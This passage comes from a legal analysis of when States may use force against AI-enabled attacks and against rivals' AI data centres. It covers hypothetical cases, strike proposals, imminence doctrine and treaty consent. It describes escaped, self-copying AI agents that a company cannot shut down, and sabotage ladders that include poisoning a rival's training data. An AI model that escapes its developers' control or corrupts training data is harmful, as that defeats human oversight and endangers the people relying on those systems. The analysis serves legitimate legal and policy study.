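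AI systems can also be wrong or deceived. Roscini notes that Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants, seems to have produced false positives in 10 percent of cases during testing. An enemy could also plant false evidence to make a third State look like the attacker, and officials with little time may simply approve what the system recommends. Because necessity is an objective requirement, ministers would need more than an estimate that another attack is 90 percent likely. They would at least need to see the grounds for that estimate.

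AI therefore seems safer for finding peaceful options that officials have missed than for deciding whether to strike, because a bad recommendation to use force could start a war, while a bad suggestion for avoiding it may waste valuable hours. If AI runs any part of the response, a human must be able to stop it when the attack ends or the Security Council takes effective action.

### Results for Cases 1 to 3

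In Case 1, State A's forces carried out a hostile operation that killed 400 people, so an international armed conflict exists. The deaths were indirect, but the ICRC counts indirect harm, and Denmark's published position includes foreseeable deaths from the failure of other systems. If the agents are still undoing repairs on the fourth day and State B's engineers cannot remove them, State B may use force against the military units and servers behind the attack, provided a milder cyber operation would not work.

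By the thirtieth day, the power is back and State B has fixed the weakness that the agents used. Without evidence of another attack, a missile strike would look like a reprisal. State B could still demand compensation and use countermeasures to obtain it. If nobody had died in the blackout, both the existence of an armed conflict and the right of self-defence would be disputable, and countermeasures would be the safer choice from the start.

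The release in Case 2 almost certainly did not start an armed conflict. The 3,000 deaths count towards intensity, but twelve people and a single release fall far short of an organised force engaged in protracted violence. The United States claimed to be in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda after 11 September 2001, but al-Qaeda had training camps, many more members and a record of earlier attacks. State B should rely on its police and on State C's help. A strike on the servers would require the disputed "unwilling or unable" doctrine and, in the ICRC's view, would start an armed conflict with State C. State B could plead necessity for disabling the servers remotely if that were the only way to prevent the second release.

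In Case 3 there is neither an armed conflict nor a right of self-defence, because no State committed a hostile act. State B should isolate its hospital networks while it waits for State C and the company to shut the agents down. If they cannot do so in time and patients are still dying, the plea of necessity may excuse a narrow operation to disable the agents on servers in State C. State B would first have to check what else runs on those servers, since they might also host another hospital's systems.

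| Case | Legal basis | Permitted response | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State A's blackout | Self-defence, with the law of armed conflict governing the fighting | Force against the source while the attack continues or if more attacks are likely, with an immediate report to the Security Council | Whether force is still necessary once the power is back |
| 2. The group's pathogen | Policing under human rights law | Arrests, lethal force if strictly unavoidable to save lives, and requests for State C to cut off the servers and preserve their data | Whether State B may use force against a private group in State C |
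| 3. The escaped agents | Policing and regulation, with the plea of necessity in an emergency | A demand for shutdown, then a narrow remote operation if nothing else would work in time | Whether the operation is really the only way, and whom else it would harm |

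## The proposals to strike data centres: what each would allow, and when

In Cases 1 to 3, State B responds to deaths that have already happened. The best-known proposals for striking data centres address a situation closer to Case 4, where a rival is building an AI system that has not yet harmed anyone. Three of the four main proposals concern superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The fourth concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people at a wide range of tasks.

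The proposals to strike data centres would allow very different things. An adviser should establish five points about each: who may strike, what triggers the strike, what the target is, what means are allowed, and what legal basis the proposal claims.

### Yudkowsky's worldwide ban

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this was far too little and called in TIME magazine for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or their armed forces. States would shut down large clusters of AI chips, limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and track the chips manufacturers sold.

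Members of the agreement would enforce the ban with air strikes. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the members should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Building the cluster would be enough to trigger a strike, so the members would not have to wait for a finished system or any sign that the country meant to attack someone.

Yudkowsky did not offer a legal ground for bombing a country that had never accepted the ban. He argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, so a war between States was the lesser danger. He urged nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. He later explained that he meant conventional strikes, even on a country with nuclear weapons, not the first use of nuclear weapons.

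The short opinion article left out much that a government would need, such as who would judge the intelligence and whether one member could strike without the others. It is now mainly of historical interest, because MIRI has since published a draft treaty that fills some of these gaps.

### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a State racing to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it loses control, everyone is at risk, and if it keeps control, it may threaten the survival of other States. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. If every government expects sabotage, none has much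 to gain by racing.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think States are already approaching it. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a State threatens to act before its rival has attacked anyone. This difference matters in law because a State that carried out the MAIM threat with missiles would be the first to use force.

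The strategy describes a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the rival's project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly sabotage it, for example by corrupting the training data so that the finished system performs badly.
3. Hackers attack it openly, for example through the cooling systems of a data centre or a nearby power plant.
4. Armed forces physically attack the data centres, which the strategy calls a kinetic attack.
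5. The dispute widens into other hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because the earlier measures should be enough. MAIM is therefore less warlike than its critics sometimes suggest, but its third step could still be very serious. If a power plant also supplied homes and hospitals, attacking it might cause a blackout like the one in Case 1. The attacking government could then have committed the first armed attack while thinking it was still below the level of military action.

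The strategy's trigger is vague. It covers "destabilizing AI projects" and bids for dominance, but each rival would have to decide when a project had become destabilising. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to one another in advance. That would help, but two governments could agree on the steps and still disagree about whether a particular training run justified any of them.

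Much of the argument is a prediction about what frightened States will do. It rests on deterrence and national survival, not on a claim that the UN Charter permits a strike. Larsen, Dean and colleagues turn the prediction into a deliberate policy in *AI 2040*. In their scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and "intentionally enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction".

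### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI published a draft treaty in September 2025 to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In November it published a longer account of how such an agreement would work, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

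The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could gather more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the ban would allow.

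The case for enforcement is that a single country could defeat the ban by ignoring it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their list of enforcement tools starts with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and ends with "Disrupt ASI [artificial superintelligence] development if needed".

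Under Article XII of the draft treaty, any party may take a "Protective Action" if there is "credible evidence" that a State or another actor is carrying out activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or "imminently intends to". The target may be a government or a company, even if its country has not joined the treaty.

Article XII requires only that the forbidden activity be imminent, and that activity might take years to produce a system capable of harming anyone. A minister who reads "imminently" as in the law of self-defence, where an armed attack must be imminent, could therefore miss how much earlier the article allows a strike.

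Article XII also requires that the activity be aimed at superintelligence. If a university secretly kept twenty H100 chips for medical research, it would exceed the chip limit, but the article would not allow anyone to bomb it. This distinction would be hard to apply, because the same chips can serve either purpose and outsiders might have to guess the university's intentions. Twenty chips also need very little space, so the target could be a room in an office building.

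Permitted measures include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, destroying AI hardware by military action, and disabling facilities or other assets that directly enable AI development. The list does not include researchers. The acting State must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", a looser standard than the law of armed conflict would impose.

The draft treats Protective Actions as a last resort. States should normally first try measures such as economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but they may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". That exception could apply in most cases, since the article itself justifies early action by the scale and speed of the threat.

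A State that acts must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to seize territory or change another country's government. The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action, and Scher and colleagues propose the United States and China as its first members. But the article does not require the Council's prior approval, so a State could destroy a data centre and learn afterwards that the Council considered the strike unnecessary.

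The draft offers two legal grounds for strikes. The first is the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and the draft adds that self-defence against superintelligence may require "pre-emptive actions". The second is the parties' agreement not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions or treat them as aggression. That agreement might help justify a strike on another party, but a treaty cannot bind a country that never joined it, and such countries are the most likely targets if the coalition works as intended. Whether Article 51 permits pre-emptive strikes on them depends on the rules about using force before an attack.

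Article XII is still a draft, so it gives no government any rights. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### What the CNAS report recommends

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers how it would affect competition between the United States and China.

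The report makes nine recommendations to American policymakers but does not recommend bombing. The closest is a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" if China seemed likely to build AGI. Others include setting up diplomatic channels with China, tracking progress towards AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

According to press accounts, Stokes treats bombing as an option. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the report as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. Stokes also considers infiltration and cyber attacks, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime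 qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes Stokes's warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. According to the press accounts, the targets could be the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, and the strikes might come before China completed it.

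Some headlines presented this as a recommendation to attack. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) is an AI-generated database entry with a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), from the German technology site WinFuture, went further. Its headline called the idea a crazy proposal and said the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres. An adviser should correct that reading if ministers repeat it. Still, an exercise about when to intervene assumes that intervention might sometimes be right, so the coverage had some basis.

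Such an exercise would have a partial precedent in an earlier RAND exercise about a Chinese AGI programme, reported in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025).

Stokes's own analysis gives reasons to hesitate before any strike. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case the United States might never identify the right moment to act. Stokes also argues that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to use it effectively. If that is right, coming second would be less disastrous than the case for a strike usually assumes. It is also unclear how much priority China gives to AGI. Stokes thinks it matters less to AI developers there than to those in Silicon Valley.

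None of the nine recommendations includes a legal justification for using force. Press accounts report one legal argument, that China's alleged theft of American intellectual property would justify stealing China's AGI technology "legally and normatively". Even if that argument is sound, it could not justify bombing the building where the technology is kept.

### Why none of them simply answers an attack

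All four proposals are mainly about stopping a rival from building a system. The draft treaty also covers deploying superintelligence, and Stokes considers strikes on a completed AGI system, but a State can deploy a system without attacking anyone. None of the proposals begins with a cyber or biological attack and sets out how the victim should respond.

In Case 1, State B can already claim self-defence, and the proposals add nothing to that claim. If the agents ran on an older AI model that the draft treaty allowed, the attack might kill 400 people without triggering Article XII.

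The proposals are even less useful in Case 2. The group runs an open-weight model, so destroying the data centre where it was trained would leave every other copy intact. Hendrycks and colleagues address such groups in a separate part of their strategy, which aims to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists by controlling chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models.

Case 3 is closer to what worries Yudkowsky, because the company has lost control of its agents. But Yudkowsky wanted to prevent dangerous systems from being built. If the agents had already copied themselves to other computers, an air strike on the company's data centre would come too late.

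The proposals apply to Case 4 in different ways. Under Yudkowsky's plan, if State A had stayed outside the ban, its campus could have been a target from the start of construction. Under MAIM, with six months remaining, State B would probably try to corrupt the training run before it considered missiles. Under Article XII, State B would need evidence that State A was aiming at superintelligence in breach of the treaty, and six months would normally leave time for sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. A government that had followed the CNAS recommendation would still have to decide whether to strike, though it would have rehearsed that decision.

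The two halls that State A's armed forces use do not affect the answer under any of the four proposals, but they will matter a great deal when the adviser asks whether the campus is a lawful target.

If a minister cites one of these proposals after a real attack, the adviser should ask whether the strike would stop that attack. Self-defence would not cover a strike whose only purpose was to use the attack as an opportunity to destroy a rival's AI programme.

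| Proposal | Who may strike | Trigger | Target | Means | Legal ground claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME (2023) | Members of a worldwide ban | A country outside the ban builds a large chip cluster | The data centre | Air strike | None; the argument is human survival |
| MAIM (2025) | Any rival State able to do so | A "destabilizing" AI project or bid for dominance | The project, its data centres and their power or cooling; in the extreme, targets unrelated to AI | Espionage, sabotage, cyber attack, then physical attack and wider hostilities | None; the argument is deterrence and national survival |
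| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | Any party to the treaty | Credible evidence of forbidden work towards superintelligence, under way or about to start | AI chips and facilities that directly enable development | Sanctions and diplomacy first unless time is short, then sabotage, seizure or military action | Self-defence under Article 51, and the parties' advance agreement |
| CNAS report (2026) | The United States | China is close to AGI or has it | Data centres that train or run the Chinese system | Recommended: a scenario exercise. Discussed: infiltration, cyber attack and bombing | None in the recommendations |

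## Testing whether force may be used before an attack

In Case 4, State A is six months from completing a powerful AI system and has not attacked anyone. Unless the Security Council authorises force, State B can lawfully use it only if self-defence allows a State to act before it is attacked. Lawyers distinguish anticipatory self-defence from preventive force. Anticipatory self-defence is force against an armed attack that is imminent but has not begun, while preventive force is used against a danger that may later become an attack. Many governments accept anticipatory self-defence and very few openly defend preventive force, so the dispute is mostly about the boundary between them.

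### Three readings of imminence

The usual starting point is the British raid on the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying rebels against British rule in Canada. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States, seized the ship, set it on fire and let it drift towards Niagara Falls. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 1842 Britain accepted that standard but maintained that the raid had met it.

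The *Caroline* is an awkward precedent because the rebels were already fighting, and because in 1837 States could still lawfully go to war for almost any reason. The UN Charter ended that freedom, and Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On the strictest reading, a State may not use force until the attack has begun. Some lawyers read Article 51 less strictly and treat an attack as begun once the attacker has irreversibly committed itself. On that view, the United States could lawfully have sunk the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor.

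A second reading allows force when an attack is about to occur. Weller (2026) writes in *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* that the other side must have decided to attack and prepared its forces to do so immediately. Weller considers Israel's first strike on Egypt in 1967 lawful on this basis, though historians still disagree about whether Egypt was going to attack.

The third reading allows force in the "last window of opportunity". Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* supported it, because a victim that waits until the final moments may no longer be able to stop a missile or a cyber operation. They would allow force only if the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim is about to lose its chance to defend itself effectively. In 2012, Sir Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a related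 list of factors for attacks by armed groups. An article in *JUSTICE* applies some of them to Iran, including any pattern of earlier attacks, the likely scale of the harm, and whether the victim could act later with less damage.

Critics think the third reading allows preventive force under another name. Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* describes a 2016 exchange in which the American lawyer Jack Goldsmith called the Obama administration's view of imminence virtually equivalent to George W. Bush's doctrine of "preemption". Bethlehem insisted that there was a big difference. There is one if lawyers take seriously whether the attacker has committed to attacking. A last chance to stop an attack that a government has decided to launch is different from a last chance to stop a rival from acquiring a weapon, but governments that strike first often treat the two as the same.

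### Osirak in 1981 and Iraq in 2003

In June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and that bombing it once it was running would spread radioactive material. This last-chance argument was fairly good as far as the reactor was concerned.

The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, quotes the American reasoning in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). The United States saw no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and held that the "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not enough to justify defensive force. Osirak, the closest precedent for bombing an unfinished data centre,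 counts against State B.

As Finucane points out, the United States did not legally justify its 2003 invasion of Iraq as preventive force. People often cite the invasion as a precedent for such force because President Bush had publicly argued for acting against threats before they fully formed. The American legal claim was that Iraq had materially breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution and that this authorized the invasion. Many governments rejected that claim, and even if it was correct, it would not help a State that had no earlier Council resolution to rely on. The invasion is more useful as a warning about evidence, because inspectors afterwards found none of the weapons stockpiles that American and British leaders had described.

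### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and senior commanders. It set out its legal case in Danon's *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2025). Israel called the operation a last resort against an imminent threat and the "last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". It also cited the hundreds of missiles Iran had fired at it in 2024, Iran's support for armed groups, its calls for Israel's destruction and its breach of nuclear safeguards. On 22 June, American aircraft joined the attack, and the US Mission to the United Nations (2025) reported the strikes to the Security Council as collective self-defence.

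The window Israel described was for stopping a weapon from being built, as at Osirak. The evidence that Iran had decided to build one was also disputed. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026) notes that the US Director of National Intelligence testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that international inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

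Some lawyers did defend the strikes. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* argues that they were a lawful response to an imminent attack. Two American lawyers avoided the question of imminence in an analysis for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. They argued that Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since at least April 2024, so Israel did not have to justify each new attack under the test that applies before a war begins.

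Governments were more divided than they had been over Osirak. The Israel Democracy Institute records that several Arab States condemned Israel, while France and Germany reaffirmed its right to self-defence. Britain called Iran's nuclear programme a serious threat and said it had not taken part in the strikes, but did not say whether they were lawful.

### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of nuclear talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to continue. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) counts nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours, which killed Iran's Supreme Leader and many of its senior commanders.

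American officials gave several justifications. President Trump said that Iran was going to attack first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the threat was imminent because Israel was about to strike Iran, which would then retaliate against American forces. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) examines this claim. If it were accepted, an ally's plan to attack would create the danger that justified joining the attack, so two allies could give each other a right to start almost any war.

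The formal justification was different again. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz called the war the latest stage of an existing armed conflict and claimed both individual self-defence and the collective defence of Israel. On 21 April the US State Department's Legal Adviser, Reed Rubinstein, developed this argument in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), saying that the fighting of June 2025 had paused but not ended, so the United States had no duty to assess necessity and proportionality again. He also said that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence".

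Finucane replies in *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (Just Security, 2026) that the argument confuses the two bodies of law. The existence of an armed conflict does not show that either side had a right to start or resume fighting. Trump had also declared the June war officially over, and Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country since then. Finucane's argument is stronger, because if a ceasefire left the right to attack intact, any State that had once fought its neighbour could bomb it years later without a new reason.

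Most international lawyers who commented considered the war unlawful, and more than 100 signed a letter saying so, according to Common Dreams. Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that there was no imminent Iranian attack "even on the broadest possible understanding of imminence".

Many governments were milder. According to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), Canada and Australia supported the American action, while Britain, France and Germany stressed that they had not taken part. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) reports that France later criticised the operation's legality, Spain and Italy rejected it, China and Russia condemned the strikes, and the African Union condemned both the strikes and Iran's response. Belgium's foreign minister said that the operation did not comply with the rules but was justified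 for global security. The resolution that the Security Council adopted condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours. It had 136 co-sponsors, according to *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026), published by Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Opinio Juris overstates the change when it concludes that the Charter's idea of self-defence now survives only as vocabulary. Custom changes when States act in the belief that the law permits what they do, and most of the supportive governments praised the aims of the war without endorsing a new legal rule. The Belgian minister even conceded the breach. The United States relied on past attacks instead of claiming a right to destroy a future capability. State B can't do the same in Case 4, because State A has never attacked it.

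### Case 4 under each reading

State B has no right of self-defence in Case 4 under any of the three readings. No attack has begun or is about to begin. The last-window reading fails because State A has not committed itself to an attack and State B still has six months to try something else. This reading does seem to give State B a stronger case than the other two, because State B may be unable to defend itself once the system is finished.

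The answer changes if State B obtains reliable evidence of an order to attack. The table assumes that the attack would be grave enough to count as an armed attack and that destroying the campus would stop it.

| Facts | Attack must have begun | Attack must be about to occur | Last window of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 4 as it stands | No | No | No |
| State A has ordered its forces to destroy State B's missiles when the system is ready, in six months | No | No | Probably not yet, because milder measures still have time to work |
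| The same order stands, the system will be ready tomorrow and nothing milder can stop the attack | No | Probably yes | Yes |
| State A has begun the attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |

State B therefore needs its intelligence agencies to find out what State A plans to do with the system. Knowing exactly how powerful the system will be is less useful legally.

### The argument that there will be no later chance

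State B's best argument is that waiting would make self-defence useless. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a State with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents. By then, State A could also have copied the system to other sites, so bombing the campus would achieve little. Rubinstein argues similarly in a footnote that the "last effective opportunity" to protect a population from a hostile regime comes before the regime obtains nuclear weapons. A law that required a State to wait for its own destruction would be hard to defend, and few governments would obey it.

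The first objection is that having a capability does not amount to an attack. In Just Security's *Expert Q&A* (2026), Michael Schmitt, Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman observe that the United States can strike potential adversaries anywhere with nuclear weapons, and that this alone gives nobody a right to attack it. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ found no general limit on a State's armaments beyond those it has accepted. International law does little to regulate peacetime weapons development, including military AI, which Lubin regrets in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*. Iran had accepted treaty limits on its nuclear work, but nothing in Case 4 suggests that State A has accepted any on AI.

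Supporters of a strike could answer that nuclear weapons leave rivals able to retaliate, while superintelligence might not. If they are right, the possible harm is greater, but that does not show that State A intends to inflict it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that States cannot trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. That distrust is a good reason to demand inspections, but it is poor evidence that the rival has decided to attack.

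The forecast is also uncertain because it depends on several uncertain steps. Suppose, for illustration, that State B's analysts see a 70 percent chance that State A finishes on time. If it does, they see a 50 percent chance that the system brings military dominance, and if that happens, a 20 percent chance that State A attacks. The chance of an attack along this path is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 7 percent. Ministers may find that risk of national defeat intolerable, but if it were enough to justify force, many States could lawfully bomb their rivals today.

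Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, think AI could solve the forecasting problem. They propose letting an advanced AI system authorise force against a grave threat years away if it calculates that acting sooner would do less harm. In their example, the system would assess in 2021 whether force would be a last resort against a threat expected in 2029. They accept that current law generally does not permit this. The main difficulty would remain even with better forecasts, because the other government may not yet have decided what to do and could still change its mind.

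State B could also take less drastic steps, such as negotiating, seeking inspections, improving its defences or going to the Security Council. Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman emphasise that failed talks do not create a right to use force. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. Their point is that rivals would have time for sabotage, but the same interval would allow time for diplomacy, which weakens the last-chance argument.

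State B's argument carries a further danger. If State B decides to bomb the campus and readies its aircraft, State A faces an attack that is imminent in the ordinary sense. State A could then strike those aircraft first, with a much stronger claim of self-defence than State B had.

### Whether seeking dominance is an act of war

Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had earlier called threats to sabotage such projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the State seeking total power is the coercive one and its rivals are only trying to preserve a balance.

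This argument has some moral weight. A government that openly planned to make every other country defenceless would have little right to complain of coercion. But the UN Charter's test for self-defence is an armed attack, not an "act of war". Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, consider it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, or even a use of force. If State A announced that it would use the system to disarm its rivals, that might be an unlawful threat of force, but State B still could not lawfully respond with force unless an attack was at least imminent.

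Rehman and colleagues also warned that a State with poor intelligence might strike too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but blame it on the race to build superintelligence. Their answer does not solve the legal problem, though it may be a fair defence of their strategy. They would have States disrupt a project when they perceive it as an imminent threat, whereas the ICJ treats the necessity of self-defence as an objective question. They also compare their approach to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which is not a secure legal precedent.

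They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, and State B would have a better case if enough governments came to treat a bid for superintelligence as an armed attack and said that the law regards it as one. Governments have not yet done this.

### Whether a treaty could make strikes lawful

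Consent is the best legal ground for one party to MIRI's draft treaty to strike another. Corn and Jensen list consent as an exception to the ban on force, and governments regularly invite foreign troops onto their territory. Consent given years ahead by treaty is less common but has precedents. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member State to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity.

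Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a State's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. The ban on aggression is also a peremptory norm, which States cannot agree to set aside, and a treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void. In Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It*, the parties promise not to treat a properly conducted strike as aggression, but under these rules that promise cannot make aggression lawful.

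Supporters of the treaty would answer that genuine consent avoids the conflict, because a strike that a State has agreed to is not force against it. That works if the State still consents at the time of the strike, but a government secretly building superintelligence will almost certainly object. Some lawyers would hold it to its earlier consent until it had lawfully left the treaty. Others think a State can withdraw consent to force at any time, even if doing so breaks the treaty. The second view seems safer, because under the first a government could give up its country's protection from bombing and a later government could not quickly restore it.

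A narrower clause would be easier to defend. The parties could consent to inspectors entering named facilities and disconnecting the chips, so that most enforcement would not require bombing. They could also require an independent finding before anyone used force.

Consent cannot justify strikes on outsiders, and the draft's appeal to Article 51 does not enlarge the right of self-defence. The coalition also could not safely threaten outsiders into joining, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an agreement void if it was obtained by an unlawful threat of force. Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman read this rule as applying only when the threat leaves the State no meaningful choice. Economic pressure to join, such as the sanctions Scher and colleagues propose, would not normally trigger the rule.

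Security Council authorisation would be a firmer basis for force. It would make a strike on a particular project lawful whether or not the target State had joined the treaty. Article 103 would then help the coalition, because the target State's duty to comply with the Council's decisions would override its obligations under other treaties.

### Announcing a readiness to strike

Deterrence depends on warning the other side what will happen if it attacks, but the Charter also bans threats to use force unlawfully, as the ICJ confirmed in its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion. Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman explain that to be unlawful, a threat must reach the other State, be credible and coercive, and concern force that has no legal basis. They conclude that American threats to attack Iran in early 2026 met these conditions.

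Suppose State B announces that it will bomb State A's campus unless training stops by 1 March, and moves aircraft within range. The ultimatum is unlawful because the strike would be unlawful, even if State A gives in and the strike never happens. State B could lawfully announce that it will defend itself against any armed attack, including one made with AI. It could also threaten sanctions.

This creates a problem for MAIM, the strategy of deterrence by sabotage, which calls for rivals to make clear in advance how they would escalate. The more precisely a State says that it will bomb a data centre when training passes a certain point, the more clearly it makes an unlawful threat. Vague warnings are harder to judge, partly because, as Lubin notes, the law on threats is underdeveloped. A State could reduce the legal risk by publishing only the non-forcible steps and reserving military force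 for responding to armed attacks.

A State that knowingly helps another to use force unlawfully, for example by lending it an air base, is also responsible for that help. Britain refused to let American aircraft use its bases before the February 2026 strikes, and Schmitt, Bridgeman and Goodman argue that the law required it to refuse.

### Sabotage below the use of force

State B has more legal room if it can slow the project without using force. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting a rival's training data ("data poisoning") is unlikely to be a use of force, and they find no rule that bans cyber sabotage as such. If State B used no force, it would not be relying on self-defence, so it would not need to prove that an attack was imminent.

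Other rules still apply. The principle of non-intervention forbids a State to coerce another over matters that the other is entitled to decide. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning might breach this principle if the saboteur intends to dictate the other State's actions or deprive it of a protected choice. In Case 4, State B would be trying to stop State A from having a technology it may lawfully build, which comes close to depriving it of such a choice. State B could reply that covert sabotage makes a project fail without forcing State A to decide anything. Governments also disagree about whether an unauthorised cyber operation inside another country breaches its sovereignty even when it coerces nobody. The sabotage might therefore be unlawful, but in most governments' view it would not entitle State A to answer with missiles if it stayed below the level of an armed attack.

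Staying below that level may be difficult. Corn and Jensen recount that in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software that eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. If State B used code to attack the campus's cooling system and the chips burned out, it would have caused physical damage, as Stuxnet did, and would probably have used force. If the emergency-call system also failed and people died because they could not call an ambulance, State A could argue that it had suffered an armed attack.

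Even corrupted training data could have this result, because State A might not notice the fault and might later use the system in its hospitals or power stations. A reasonable State would expect that if it knew State A planned to use the system there. State B should therefore find out what State A will use the system for before corrupting it, and should choose a fault that disables the system over one that makes it unreliable in ways nobody can see.

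## Deciding whether a data centre is a military objective, with the strikes of 2026 as cases

A State that may lawfully use force must still choose lawful targets. A data centre is ordinarily a civilian object, and armed forces may attack it only if it has become a military objective. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for this. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

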